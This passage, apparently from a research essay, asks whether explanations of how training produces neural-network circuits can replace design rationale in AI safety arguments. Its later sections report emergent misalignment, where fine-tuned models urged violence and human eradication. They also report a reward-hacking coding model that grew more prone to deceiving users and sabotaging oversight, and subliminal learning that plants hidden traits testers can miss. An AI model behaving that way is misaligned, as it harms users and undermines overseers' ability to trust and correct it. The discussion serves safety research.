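γ* = √(2/27) / (√*p* · (*p* − 1))

In any network that reaches this margin, all three lists of weights in each active neuron are cosine waves with the same frequency, and the starting points of the waves in *u* and *v* add up to that of the wave in *w*. Every frequency from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2 also appears in at least one of the network's neurons. For *p* = 113, the largest margin is about 0.00023, compared with about 0.00003 for a memorising network of the same total size with the weights in each neuron evenly balanced.

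The proof goes roughly like this:

1. The margin depends on the worst wrong answer to the worst sum, which is hard to analyse because all the neurons affect it together. So compare the right answer with the *average* wrong answer, and average over all the sums. This average splits into a separate contribution from each neuron, and it can't be smaller than the true margin.
2. Any list of *p* weights is a combination of waves with different frequencies. When we average over every pair of inputs, products of waves with different frequencies cancel. A neuron's contribution is therefore a sum with one term per frequency, and each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in *u*, *v* and *w*.
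3. A frequency that gets a share *s* of a neuron's squared size contributes at most in proportion to *s*^1.5. Giving everything to one frequency yields 1. Splitting it equally between two yields 2 × 0.5^1.5, or about 0.71, and splitting it among 56 yields about 0.13. The best neuron therefore uses a single frequency.
4. Eight such neurons with suitable starting points produce the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*) for one frequency *k*. If the network includes every frequency equally, all the wrong answers get the same score on every sum. The average wrong answer is then also the worst, so the network that is best on average has the largest true margin as well.
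5. Any network with the largest margin must score all wrong answers equally. That requires every frequency, and since each neuron supplies only one, none can be missing.

The calculations in the table show how much the extra frequencies help when *p* = 113. They compare a single frequency with the five in the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, weighted equally, and with all 56.

| Frequencies | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Gap | Gap per frequency |
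|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 0.48 |
| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 56.5 | 1.01 |

The last column is the fair comparison, because a network with a fixed total size has to share it among the frequencies. (The published proof gives the wrong answers' score as 0 instead of −0.5, but the argument only needs the wrong answers to be equal.)

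Morwani and colleagues also trained networks with 500 neurons on sums with *p* = 71. When they used squaring neurons and their own penalty on weight size, the margin approached the predicted maximum and nearly every neuron had just one frequency. When they used the usual penalty and ReLU neurons, which are more common and output zero for negative inputs, a typical neuron's main frequency accounted for about 90% of its power. In both cases, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

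The theory predicted the value of the maximum margin, using a formula with no adjustable numbers that could have made it fit. The circles were not a prediction, since Nanda and colleagues had already found them. The same approach worked on a different task, in which the answer depends on the product of four out of ten inputs, each either 1 or −1. The theory predicts that a neuron should give equally large weights to the four relevant inputs and zero weight to the others, and the trained network did this.

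### How many frequencies, and which

The theorem fits the network that inspired it less well, since that network used five frequencies rather than the 56 the theorem predicts. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) likewise found only six to eight significant frequencies in networks that process their inputs one after another.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* traced the difference to the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, as the theorem requires, if each number enters on its own input. Networks that first learn their own representation of the numbers, or have a second hidden layer, learn only a handful. The researchers also proved that a handful is enough for a reasonable margin. By their formula, four frequencies chosen at random for *p* =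 113 have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead by more than a tenth of its score. But they say they don't know why networks with these changes to the architecture learn so few.

The learning rule matters too. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained by the usual method needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, while networks trained by an alternative called DFC needed 9.3. The margin argument doesn't explain this difference, because it describes the best possible network and leaves out how training gets there.

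For the same reason, it can't explain which frequency a particular neuron ends up with. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the weights through training to explain this. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. If those weights are small, each frequency grows independently, and it grows faster the stronger it is and the better its waves line up between the neuron's input and output weights. The frequency with the best start soon outgrows the rest. This theory can predict the winning frequency from the starting weights, but it also implies that a neuron gets frequency 41 rather than 42 mostly by luck.

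The result also depends on having many neurons. Morwani and colleagues' theorem requires at least 4(*p* − 1), and Memana (2026) showed in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a neuron trained alone needn't settle on one frequency. This is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that the task alone doesn't guarantee the single-frequency pattern.

The explanation may also be circular, because He and colleagues describe the weights as waves from the outset, and they knew to do so from earlier studies that had found waves in trained networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to derive the waves from the training examples. For each first number *a*, the examples pair every second number *b* with an answer that is *a* steps further round the circle. Early in training, when the weights are small, these shifts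 dominate the changes to the weights. All such shifts have the same natural patterns, or eigenvectors, which are waves. Someone could therefore have predicted the waves without ever having seen a trained network.

In their theory, weight decay also acts as a threshold, because a neuron survives only if its best frequency grows faster than the decay shrinks it. In an experiment where 10% of the training answers were random, a network without weight decay memorised all the training answers and got none of the unseen sums right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it still memorised the false answers but got nearly all the unseen sums right. At 0.0005 it did not memorise the false answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. Wang, Yao and colleagues then applied the theory to XOR and found the frequency it had predicted. This is better evidence than another derivation of the circles, because the answer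 wasn't known beforehand.

### Repetition and induction heads

Nobody can write out a language model's whole data set as a table of shifts, so researchers have looked for simple properties of text that might produce particular circuits. The best-studied case is the induction head. If a text contains A followed by B and A then appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Such heads may underlie much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is given.

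In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan and colleagues trained networks on sequences of images and labels and varied the statistics of the sequences. A network could label an image from earlier examples in the sequence or from what it had stored in its weights. In-context learning was stronger when items came in bursts, when there were many rare classes, and when a label's meaning changed from one sequence to another. A skewed distribution, with a few very common classes and many rare ones, let a network use both methods. Natural language has all these properties. But realistic data produced in-context learning in transformers and not in recurrent networks, so the data alone can't explain it.

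Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied ordinary text. They found that the moment when induction heads form depends on the batch size *B* (the number of passages in each training step) and the context size *C* (the number of tokens in each passage):

*N* = e^13.26 · *B*^0.63 · *C*^0.38

Here *N* is the number of training tokens the model has processed when the heads appear. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of passages raises this to about 71 million. Model size made no significant difference, and across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the formula's values correlated with the observed ones at 0.986.

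The formula fits impressively well, but its three numbers came from a regression on trained models. It should help a developer predict when the heads will form in the next training run, though it doesn't explain why they form.

The experiments with altered data provide more evidence about the cause. Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context sizes fixed and selected passages with more or fewer repeated pairs of adjacent tokens. More repetition led to stronger induction heads but didn't significantly change when they appeared. When only 30% of the passages contained repeated pairs, the heads never formed. In artificial languages, frequent and reliable repetition was enough to produce them. The other statistics tested, including how skewed the distribution of tokens was, mattered only when repetition was near the minimum needed. So the properties that Chan and colleagues studied are probably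 not equally important for text.

The heads also formed slightly before the models started completing repeated pairs correctly. Aoyama and colleagues note that Reddy had found the same order. This order is consistent with the heads causing the ability, but the heads and the ability could also have a common cause.

### Shapes that come from the data

A training explanation can sometimes predict the geometry of a network's internal activity. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. For example, a machine might be stuck in one of two states. In the first state, 80% of its outputs are 1s, and in the second, 20% are. An observer who initially considers both states equally likely should assign the first state a probability of 80% after seeing one 1, and about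 94% after seeing two.

The best possible predictor keeps track of these probabilities. One of the processes Shai and colleagues used switches between three hidden states. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and together the beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues worked out this fractal from the process alone. They then looked for it in the residual stream, the running total of activity that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, and found a close match in a flat, two-dimensional slice.

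The shape was predicted, but the map from the network's activity to the triangle was fitted afterwards. The map was linear, so it couldn't have created a fractal by itself. This avoids the problem with flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues identified. The match shows that the network's activity contains the information in an orderly form. It doesn't by itself show that the network uses the information, although the match was better in networks that predicted better.

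Real text has no known generating process, but some of its statistics are simple enough to use in an explanation. Language models tend to represent the months of the year as points on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains this by how often the names of months occur near each other. In the paper's data, that frequency depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are, so April and June occur near each other about as often as September and November.

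Their proof concerns word embeddings, which are simple models that represent each word as a list of numbers. These models learn only from how often words occur together, roughly through the quantity

*M*(*i*, *j*) ≈ log( *P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*)) )

*M* is zero if words *i* and *j* occur together as often as chance would suggest, and positive if they do so more often. If *M* for two months depends only on the gap between them, moving every month forward by one leaves *M* unchanged. The natural patterns are then waves, as with the shifts in modular addition. The slowest pair of waves places each month 30° further round a circle than the last. Years don't wrap around as months do, so they form a curve with ripples instead of a closed loop.

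These shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activity of large language models, though the proof doesn't cover the large models. Other researchers had already found the circle, and Karkada and colleagues had to fit the number that sets how quickly the association between words fades with distance. But their theory also made some new predictions, and these held up. One was how the error should fall as a simple decoder uses more of the waves to read a year from a word's embedding.

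The result affects what we can say the circle is for. Word embeddings have the circle even though they do no month arithmetic, such as working out which month comes five months after November. A language model may well use the circle for such arithmetic, but finding it there doesn't show that it exists for that purpose. If the statistics of the text produce the circle before any circuit uses it, then month arithmetic is a later use of an existing structure.

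Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the circle still appeared in embeddings of moderate size. The use of many other words varies with the time of year, so the words around a month also indicate its place in the calendar. The structure therefore comes from the vocabulary as a whole rather than from a small set of sentences.

### Influence functions

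To trace a circuit to particular training examples, a researcher could remove some examples, train the model again and see whether the circuit still forms. This is much too expensive to do for every example. Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If the weight given to a training example *z* rises by a small amount ε, some measured quantity *f* changes by approximately

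Δ*f* ≈ −ε · ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

θ stands for all the network's weights. ∇*L*(*z*, θ) lists how the penalty on *z* changes with each weight, and ∇*f*(θ) does the same for the measured quantity. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average penalty, which describes how sharply that penalty curves as the weights change. If it curves sharply in some direction, the other examples keep *z* from moving the weights far that way.

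A model with a single weight *w* gives a small example. It is trained to match the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a penalty of ½(*w* − *x*)² for each number *x*. Training settles on the average, 3. *H* is 1, and the slope of the penalty for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. Removing one of three examples means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that *w* will change by −1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change, because it ignores how removing an example changes the curvature.

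That error is negligible with billions of examples. Another arises because the formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley, which is rarely true of a large network. *H* is also impossible to compute in full, because for a model with a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries. A common approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its part of *H* from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with about two million.

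Most research of this kind has measured influence on a model's outputs. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Chen and colleagues applied influence functions to internal parts, such as attention heads and features. They then intervened on the training data to check whether the examples with high scores affected how the circuit formed. This check matters because the scores are estimates calculated after training, and a researcher can't confirm them by looking at the finished model.

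The method requires someone to have found the component first. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) avoids this requirement by fitting a readable set of rules, based on the model's features, that imitates some aspect of the model's behaviour. It then traces changes in those rules to individual training examples. This makes the method easier to apply but adds a step that could go wrong. If the rules imitate the model poorly, the method may accurately trace the origin of behaviour the model doesn't have.

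The months example also suggests a limit on attribution to single training examples. Sentences that mention two months could well get high influence scores, yet the months' representations still form a circle when all of those sentences are removed from the training data. Circuit researchers met the same problem when they removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small and backup heads took over.

### Saved checkpoints and chosen structures

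Saphra proposed repeating an analysis on several checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, which takes little extra work. But these copies often start too late. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the earliest regular checkpoint of the OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed. They found only one public family of models, Pythia, with early enough checkpoints.

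Timaeus, a research group that studies how networks develop, measures susceptibilities, which are roughly how a part of the network responds to a small change in the data. Its *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped these responses in a small language model at four training steps, from 900 to 49,900. The maps showed the induction circuit developing, as the researchers expected from earlier work, and an unexpected structure that seems to count spacing tokens such as blanks and line breaks. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) made a similar map of the smallest Pythia model from 780,000 measurements. The points fell into hundreds of clusters, including one for words that start sentences and others for mathematics and code.

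These maps are useful for discovery but weaker as explanations, because researchers name the clusters after seeing them, and almost any cluster of text will have something in common. A better test is to choose a structure first and then try to produce it.

*Patterning* (2026), also from Timaeus, uses susceptibilities to calculate how to change the mix of training data so that a chosen internal structure will grow or shrink, and then trains a new model on that mix. In one experiment the researchers stunted the spacing structure found in the earlier work, and in another they grew a similar structure for delimiters, the symbols that separate pieces of text. They also trained networks to judge whether parentheses balance, a task that two different algorithms can solve, and used the data to select which algorithm the networks learned.

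This comes closer than the other work to choosing a mechanism on purpose, because the researchers specify the result and the change to the data before training starts. Their calculation relies on an idealised account of learning, and they describe its match to ordinary training as a hypothesis that their experiments support. The calculation also requires knowing which structures are possible. They knew of two algorithms for the parentheses task, but nobody has a list of the possible structures for refusing a dangerous request.

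## Whether a training explanation can replace design intent

Researchers can explain a few circuits by the objective and data that produced them, and they have begun to choose data so that a particular structure will form. A developer might therefore hope to write the missing design rationale for a network from its training records. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A safety argument needs the information in a design rationale, and it doesn't matter whether that information was ever in a designer's mind.
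2. The training set-up (the objective, data, architecture and learning procedure) and the seed together determine which circuits arise.
3. People can state how the circuits depend on the set-up in terms they can use.
4. Such a statement supplies the intent, the rejected alternatives and the assumptions.

The first three hold with qualifications. The fourth fails for intent, mostly fails for rejected alternatives, and partly holds for assumptions.

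### Reasons without a designer

Engineers already accept some reasons written after the fact, as Parnas and Clements advised, because readers can check them. A hospital about to change the drug concentration in the infusion pump needs to know that the alarm's threshold depends on that concentration, and it can use this information no matter who supplies it.

But a designer's reason both explains a feature and justifies it. "More than 125 mg/h is dangerous" explains why the alarm is there, because the designers acted on it, and justifies the alarm, because it is a good reason to have one. Outside design, an explanation often doesn't justify the thing it explains. Metal fatigue can fully explain a crack in a bridge without giving anyone a reason to keep the crack. Training explanations are similar. If attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 exists because lowering the scores of repeated words reduced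 the prediction penalty, that explains the head, but whether a model ought to contain such a head depends on what people want from the model.

However, the justification for a part can come from someone who didn't make it. An engineer who inspects an old bridge can vouch for a beam that someone else designed, after checking that it carries the load. A developer could likewise study a circuit, conclude that it helps prevent misuse, and take responsibility for relying on it. So the premise still holds in a weaker form, which requires someone accountable to adopt the reason even if nobody had it in advance.

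### What depends on the seed

Training is a computation, so the same code, data and seed give the same weights, apart from small rounding differences when many processors add numbers in a varying order. The second premise, taken literally, is therefore almost trivially true. But much of the outcome may depend on the seed, which provides no reason for that outcome.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on new data resembling the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the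 standard deviation rose about 20-fold, to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The same thing happened with a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in the random start of their last stage of training, then tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Performance varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions gave about equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly on the fifth. Such variation remains a problem in medical research, and *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates how much more evidence researchers need because of it before they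 claim that one model beats another.

Any explanation of why one of these models works better with the new camera than another would ultimately rest on their different random seeds. A developer can respond by training the model several times and claiming only the properties that appear every time. This works well for small networks, but nobody trains a leading language model from scratch 50 times. Repeating only the last stage of training takes less compute, and D'Amour and colleagues did this 30 times with a large image model. Accuracy on low-contrast images still had about 20 times the spread of accuracy on ordinary ones. A safety argument can therefore use the second premise only for properties that the training set-up produces with every seed, and developers have few ways to identify those properties in the largest models.

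### Predicting the effects of narrow training

The third premise has some support from small cases, such as the prediction that networks doing modular addition will favour large margins. Language models are a harder test. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. The flaws in the code therefore can't be the whole cause.

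Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and picked out the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers. Then they added or subtracted these features one at a time and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

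According to their training explanation, the model learns during pre-training to predict many kinds of character, including villains, because the text contains them. Fine-tuning on bad advice then penalises the model for giving good advice. Strengthening a villain feature makes the bad advice more probable and so lowers the penalty. But the feature also affects much else that villains would say, so the model's behaviour gets worse in general. This is the kind of explanation the third premise requires, since it connects a named internal feature to the data and the objective.

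Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, went further and predicted the effect before training. For each of 822 test prompts, they recorded the activity *x* in the middle layers of the original model, and compared it with the average activity μ for the prompts in the fine-tuning data:

distance = 1 − (*x* · μ) / (|*x*| |μ|)

The distance between a prompt and the fine-tuning data is zero if the two point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the prompts closest to the fine-tuning data tended to draw the most harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer in each model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang,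 Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activity to account for between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores across questions, but they had to fit their method to scores from the fine-tuned model. The distance needs no such fitting, so researchers can use it to predict part of the damage from the original model and the data alone.

However, the explanations conflict. Li and colleagues reject the persona account because when they told an unmodified model to be evil, the harm in its answers was almost unrelated to distance from the fine-tuning data. They conclude that fine-tuning does something other than switch the model to an evil persona. That seems right for a complete switch, but the result is weaker evidence against the version that Wang and colleagues defend, in which training strengthens certain features, since it could strengthen them most for prompts like those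 in the data. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each explanation is based on different models, data and settings, and nobody has compared them under the same conditions.

The link to the data is also weaker than the persona account suggests. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, took features that cause misalignment in four open models and searched a million web documents for the text that activates them most. The documents they found featured villains, domination and cruelty, much as the persona account predicts. But when the researchers recast the best-matching documents as answers to questions and fine-tuned models on them, at most 4.6% of responses were both coherent and misaligned, and the model that reached 4.6% gave incoherent responses almost a third of the time. Fine-tuning on new questions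 and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.8%, with far fewer incoherent responses.

Fine-tuning on a document is a poor test of what the document did in pre-training, so the features may still come from the villains. But the synthetic answers had a much stronger effect, and Vetter and colleagues couldn't determine whether the format or the machine-written phrasing was responsible. Zhang and colleagues also found broad misalignment when they fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site, especially with the answers that readers had voted down most.

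A statement can be useful before anyone has the full theory. Nineteenth-century railway engineers designed axles from tables of fatigue tests decades before there was a theory of how cracks grow, but they needed to know the range of loads the tables covered. The distance rule also has a limited range. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly changes its meaning, the average harm score for that question varied by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale, and distance predicted almost none of this variation. Another measure predicted it fairly well, but they had to fit it to the fine-tuned model's answers, so a developer couldn't have used it beforehand. The third premise is true of some dependences within some range, and a safety argument would have to state that range.

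### What training rewarded and what people wanted

The fourth premise is most appealing when applied to intent, because people choose an objective for a reason. A company that trains a model on thousands of refusals evidently wants refusals. If the training records contain those examples, it seems that anyone could infer the intent from them.

In a 2021 experiment reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and picks up a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the far right in every training level. When the researchers moved it, the network still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The result was the same with several random seeds. The researchers call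 this goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the researchers wanted, so a better objective wouldn't have helped. But in the training levels, running to the right earned the same reward as getting the coin, so the training records fit either goal. The infusion pump was similar, because an alarm on the flow rate matched a limit on the dose only while the drug's concentration was 1 mg/ml.

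In another of their experiments, they trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things. The training doesn't settle this, because every target had been both yellow and a line, so someone has to ask the designers.

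Language models show a second gap, between the reward and what people want. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to earn reward on real coding tasks by cheating. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, yet it had become more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight. They also describe a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained, for internal use, to answer every request. This model sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users unprompted, a previously unknown behaviour that the researchers think probably came from that training. In both cases, an explanation based on the objective could be accurate and still describe something the developer would want to remove.

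Developers can improve the data so that it expresses their intent better. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that networks trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find it anywhere. But the researchers knew which detail to vary because they already knew they wanted the network to get the coin. They used their intent to correct the training, so they couldn't have inferred it from the training. A developer who needs intent for a safety argument has to state it separately, as some companies now do in written specifications for their models. The training objective and data can then serve as evidence of how hard the developer tried to achieve it.

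### Solutions that training did not reach

A rejected alternative in a design record is an option that someone considered and turned down for a reason. Training has no exact equivalent, because gradient descent doesn't compare finished solutions. The best defence of using a training explanation in place of design intent is that researchers can make the comparison afterwards. For example, a network could do modular addition by memorising every sum, and margin theory gives a reason why training tends not to produce that solution.

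Emergent misalignment provides a second case. A model could satisfy its fine-tuning data by writing bad code and changing nothing else. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) produced such narrow solutions by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's answers. Zhang and colleagues summarise this work as showing that training reaches the general solution much more easily because it is more efficient and more stable. To look for further alternatives, they fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several different learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model with an equal or lower penalty, though they caution that all the runs may have found the same solution, or different solutions with the same fault. Still, the narrow solution resembles a rejected alternative fairly closely, since people know what it is and roughly why training usually leads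 to the general one instead.

In other cases, several solutions are about equally good and minor details determine which one training finds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which adds the two numbers' angles around a circle, and others used a different method. Zhong and colleagues call the first method the clock and the second the pizza.

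The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all come to 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 2 and 8. Each other total has its own line, so the network can find the total from the line closest to the midpoint. The points closest to any one line form two opposite slices of the circle, which give the method its name. The midpoint doesn't identify the total when the two numbers are directly opposite each other, because it is then always the centre of the clock. For example, 5 + 11 comes to 4 and 1 + 7 comes to 8, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

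With *w* = 2π*k*/*p* as before, the two methods give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza shrinks every score when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 2. The right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong answer by 0.34 in the first sum and 0.08 in the second, while the clock gives a lead of 0.38 in both.

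Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. In one pizza network, the formula with the extra factor accounted for 99% of the variation in the output scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock's formula. When they kept only one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

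The pizza network had a simplified architecture in which attention was constant. The clock multiplies one input by another, which ordinary attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values. But architecture alone doesn't determine which method a network learns. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in settings and starting weights could lead to different methods from the same training data, and that some networks ran several imperfect pizzas side by side. It would be odd to say that training rejected the pizza in a network that learned the clock, when a slightly different width or set of starting weights might have reversed the result.

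*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and pizza methods are versions of one method. The idea comes from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number by its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, for instance, only 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Because 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but a neuron with frequency 15 responds to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 3.9 apart, or roughly every fourth number. Groups of neurons with different spacings can together single out one answer. The paper found this pattern in a clock network and in one of the pizza networks, whose neurons looked the same as those in simpler networks once the numbers were reordered.

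If that is right, the choice between clock and pizza is a detail, and the set-up may still determine the method at a more abstract level. That strengthens the second premise, but it helps less with safety. Safety engineers care about alternative methods mainly because they fail in different places, and the abstract description leaves out details such as the pizza method's difficulty with opposite numbers.

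Even when we know why training did not produce a solution, that reason differs from a designer's reason for rejecting one. The pump's designers rejected a hard stop because patients could collapse. Training does not produce a solution if it has a higher penalty or is harder to reach, regardless of harm. According to Soligo and colleagues, the safer solution is the one that training does not produce in emergent misalignment.

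### Regularities that nobody listed

Training explanations are best at supplying the assumptions behind a network's behaviour. "The coin is always at the right-hand end" is a fact about the training levels that explains what the network does, predicts when it will fail, and is easy to check in a new level. It could go straight into a safety file. A developer can also monitor some assumptions inside the model. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good fine-tuning data. When only 5% of the examples were bad, their test for misalignment still showed 0%, but the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active, which would have warned a developer who was monitoring it.

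It is hard to know what to list. Before emergent misalignment was discovered, nobody would have written "the examples don't imply malice" in a safety file. Researchers have since produced it with data that looks innocuous, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, including a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos. The format of the data and the length of its responses can matter too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that the lengths of the responses in the data explained most of the effect.

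Subliminal learning is a more serious problem, because even a careful reading of the training data doesn't help explain the model's behavior. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls, even though it never saw the instruction about them and a reader would have found only numbers in its training data.

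The effect also depends on how the student learns. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned students on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats. When they adjusted all of the student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. They also tried a cheaper and very common method called low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

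*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

Here *W*₀ is a frozen table of weights, α sets the size of the addition, and *B* and *A* are two thin tables whose shorter side is the rank *r*. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, rank 1 means training 2,000 numbers instead of a million. With rank 1, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect occurs only with LoRA and is strongest at middling ranks. Feng and colleagues found otherwise. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect weakened steadily as the rank rose. Other ways of restricting the change to the model also strengthened the effect, and full fine-tuning could pass on the preference too, though it needed far more data. This makes it harder to list the assumptions behind a training explanation, because developers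 often use such restrictions to limit side effects. Data that seemed harmless under one learning procedure may need checking again under another.

Testing the student for unwanted traits can miss them. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, with a line at the start of each conversation introducing the model as ChatGPT. With that line, 98% of the student's answers to questions about favourite animals mentioned wolves. With a line correctly introducing it as Qwen, under 1% did, so a tester who used only the Qwen line would have missed the preference.

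Developers could instead track where the data came from. Cloud and colleagues reported that a student picks up a trait from a teacher's numbers only if both share the same original model, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between models with different originals. A rule against training on the output of closely related models with unknown traits would therefore remove much of the risk, and traceability systems are good at recording where data came from.

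It wouldn't remove all of it, because a bias can also enter through the selection of data that no biased model wrote. In a method called logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, the training data are pairs of answers from an existing collection, one preferred and one rejected. The method scores each pair by how far a biasing instruction *s* shifts a model towards the preferred answer:

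score = log( *P*(preferred | *s*) / *P*(rejected | *s*) ) − log( *P*(preferred) / *P*(rejected) )

If the model assigns the two answers equal probability without the instruction, and makes the preferred answer twice as likely as the other with it, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Someone who keeps only the highest-scoring pairs can pass the bias on to a student model, even though every answer was already in the collection. A record of the data's origins would need to cover who wrote the data, who selected it, and how they selected it.

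A training explanation can therefore supply real assumptions, and each one that researchers find improves a safety argument, but it can't show that the list of assumptions is complete. A designer's list is incomplete too, as the pump's was, but designers can at least look for gaps in things they chose and understood, while the regularity that matters in training data may be invisible to any reader.

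| Part of a design rationale | Nearest counterpart in training | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The objective, and the examples that training rewarded | Whether anyone wanted the result, and which goal was meant when the data fit several |
| Rejected alternatives | Solutions that other seeds or settings reach, or that researchers construct afterwards | Any sign that someone considered them, and most of the alternatives themselves |
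| Reasons for rejecting them | A higher penalty, a smaller margin, or a solution that is harder for training to reach | Reasons concerning harm, and any reason at all where the seed made the difference |
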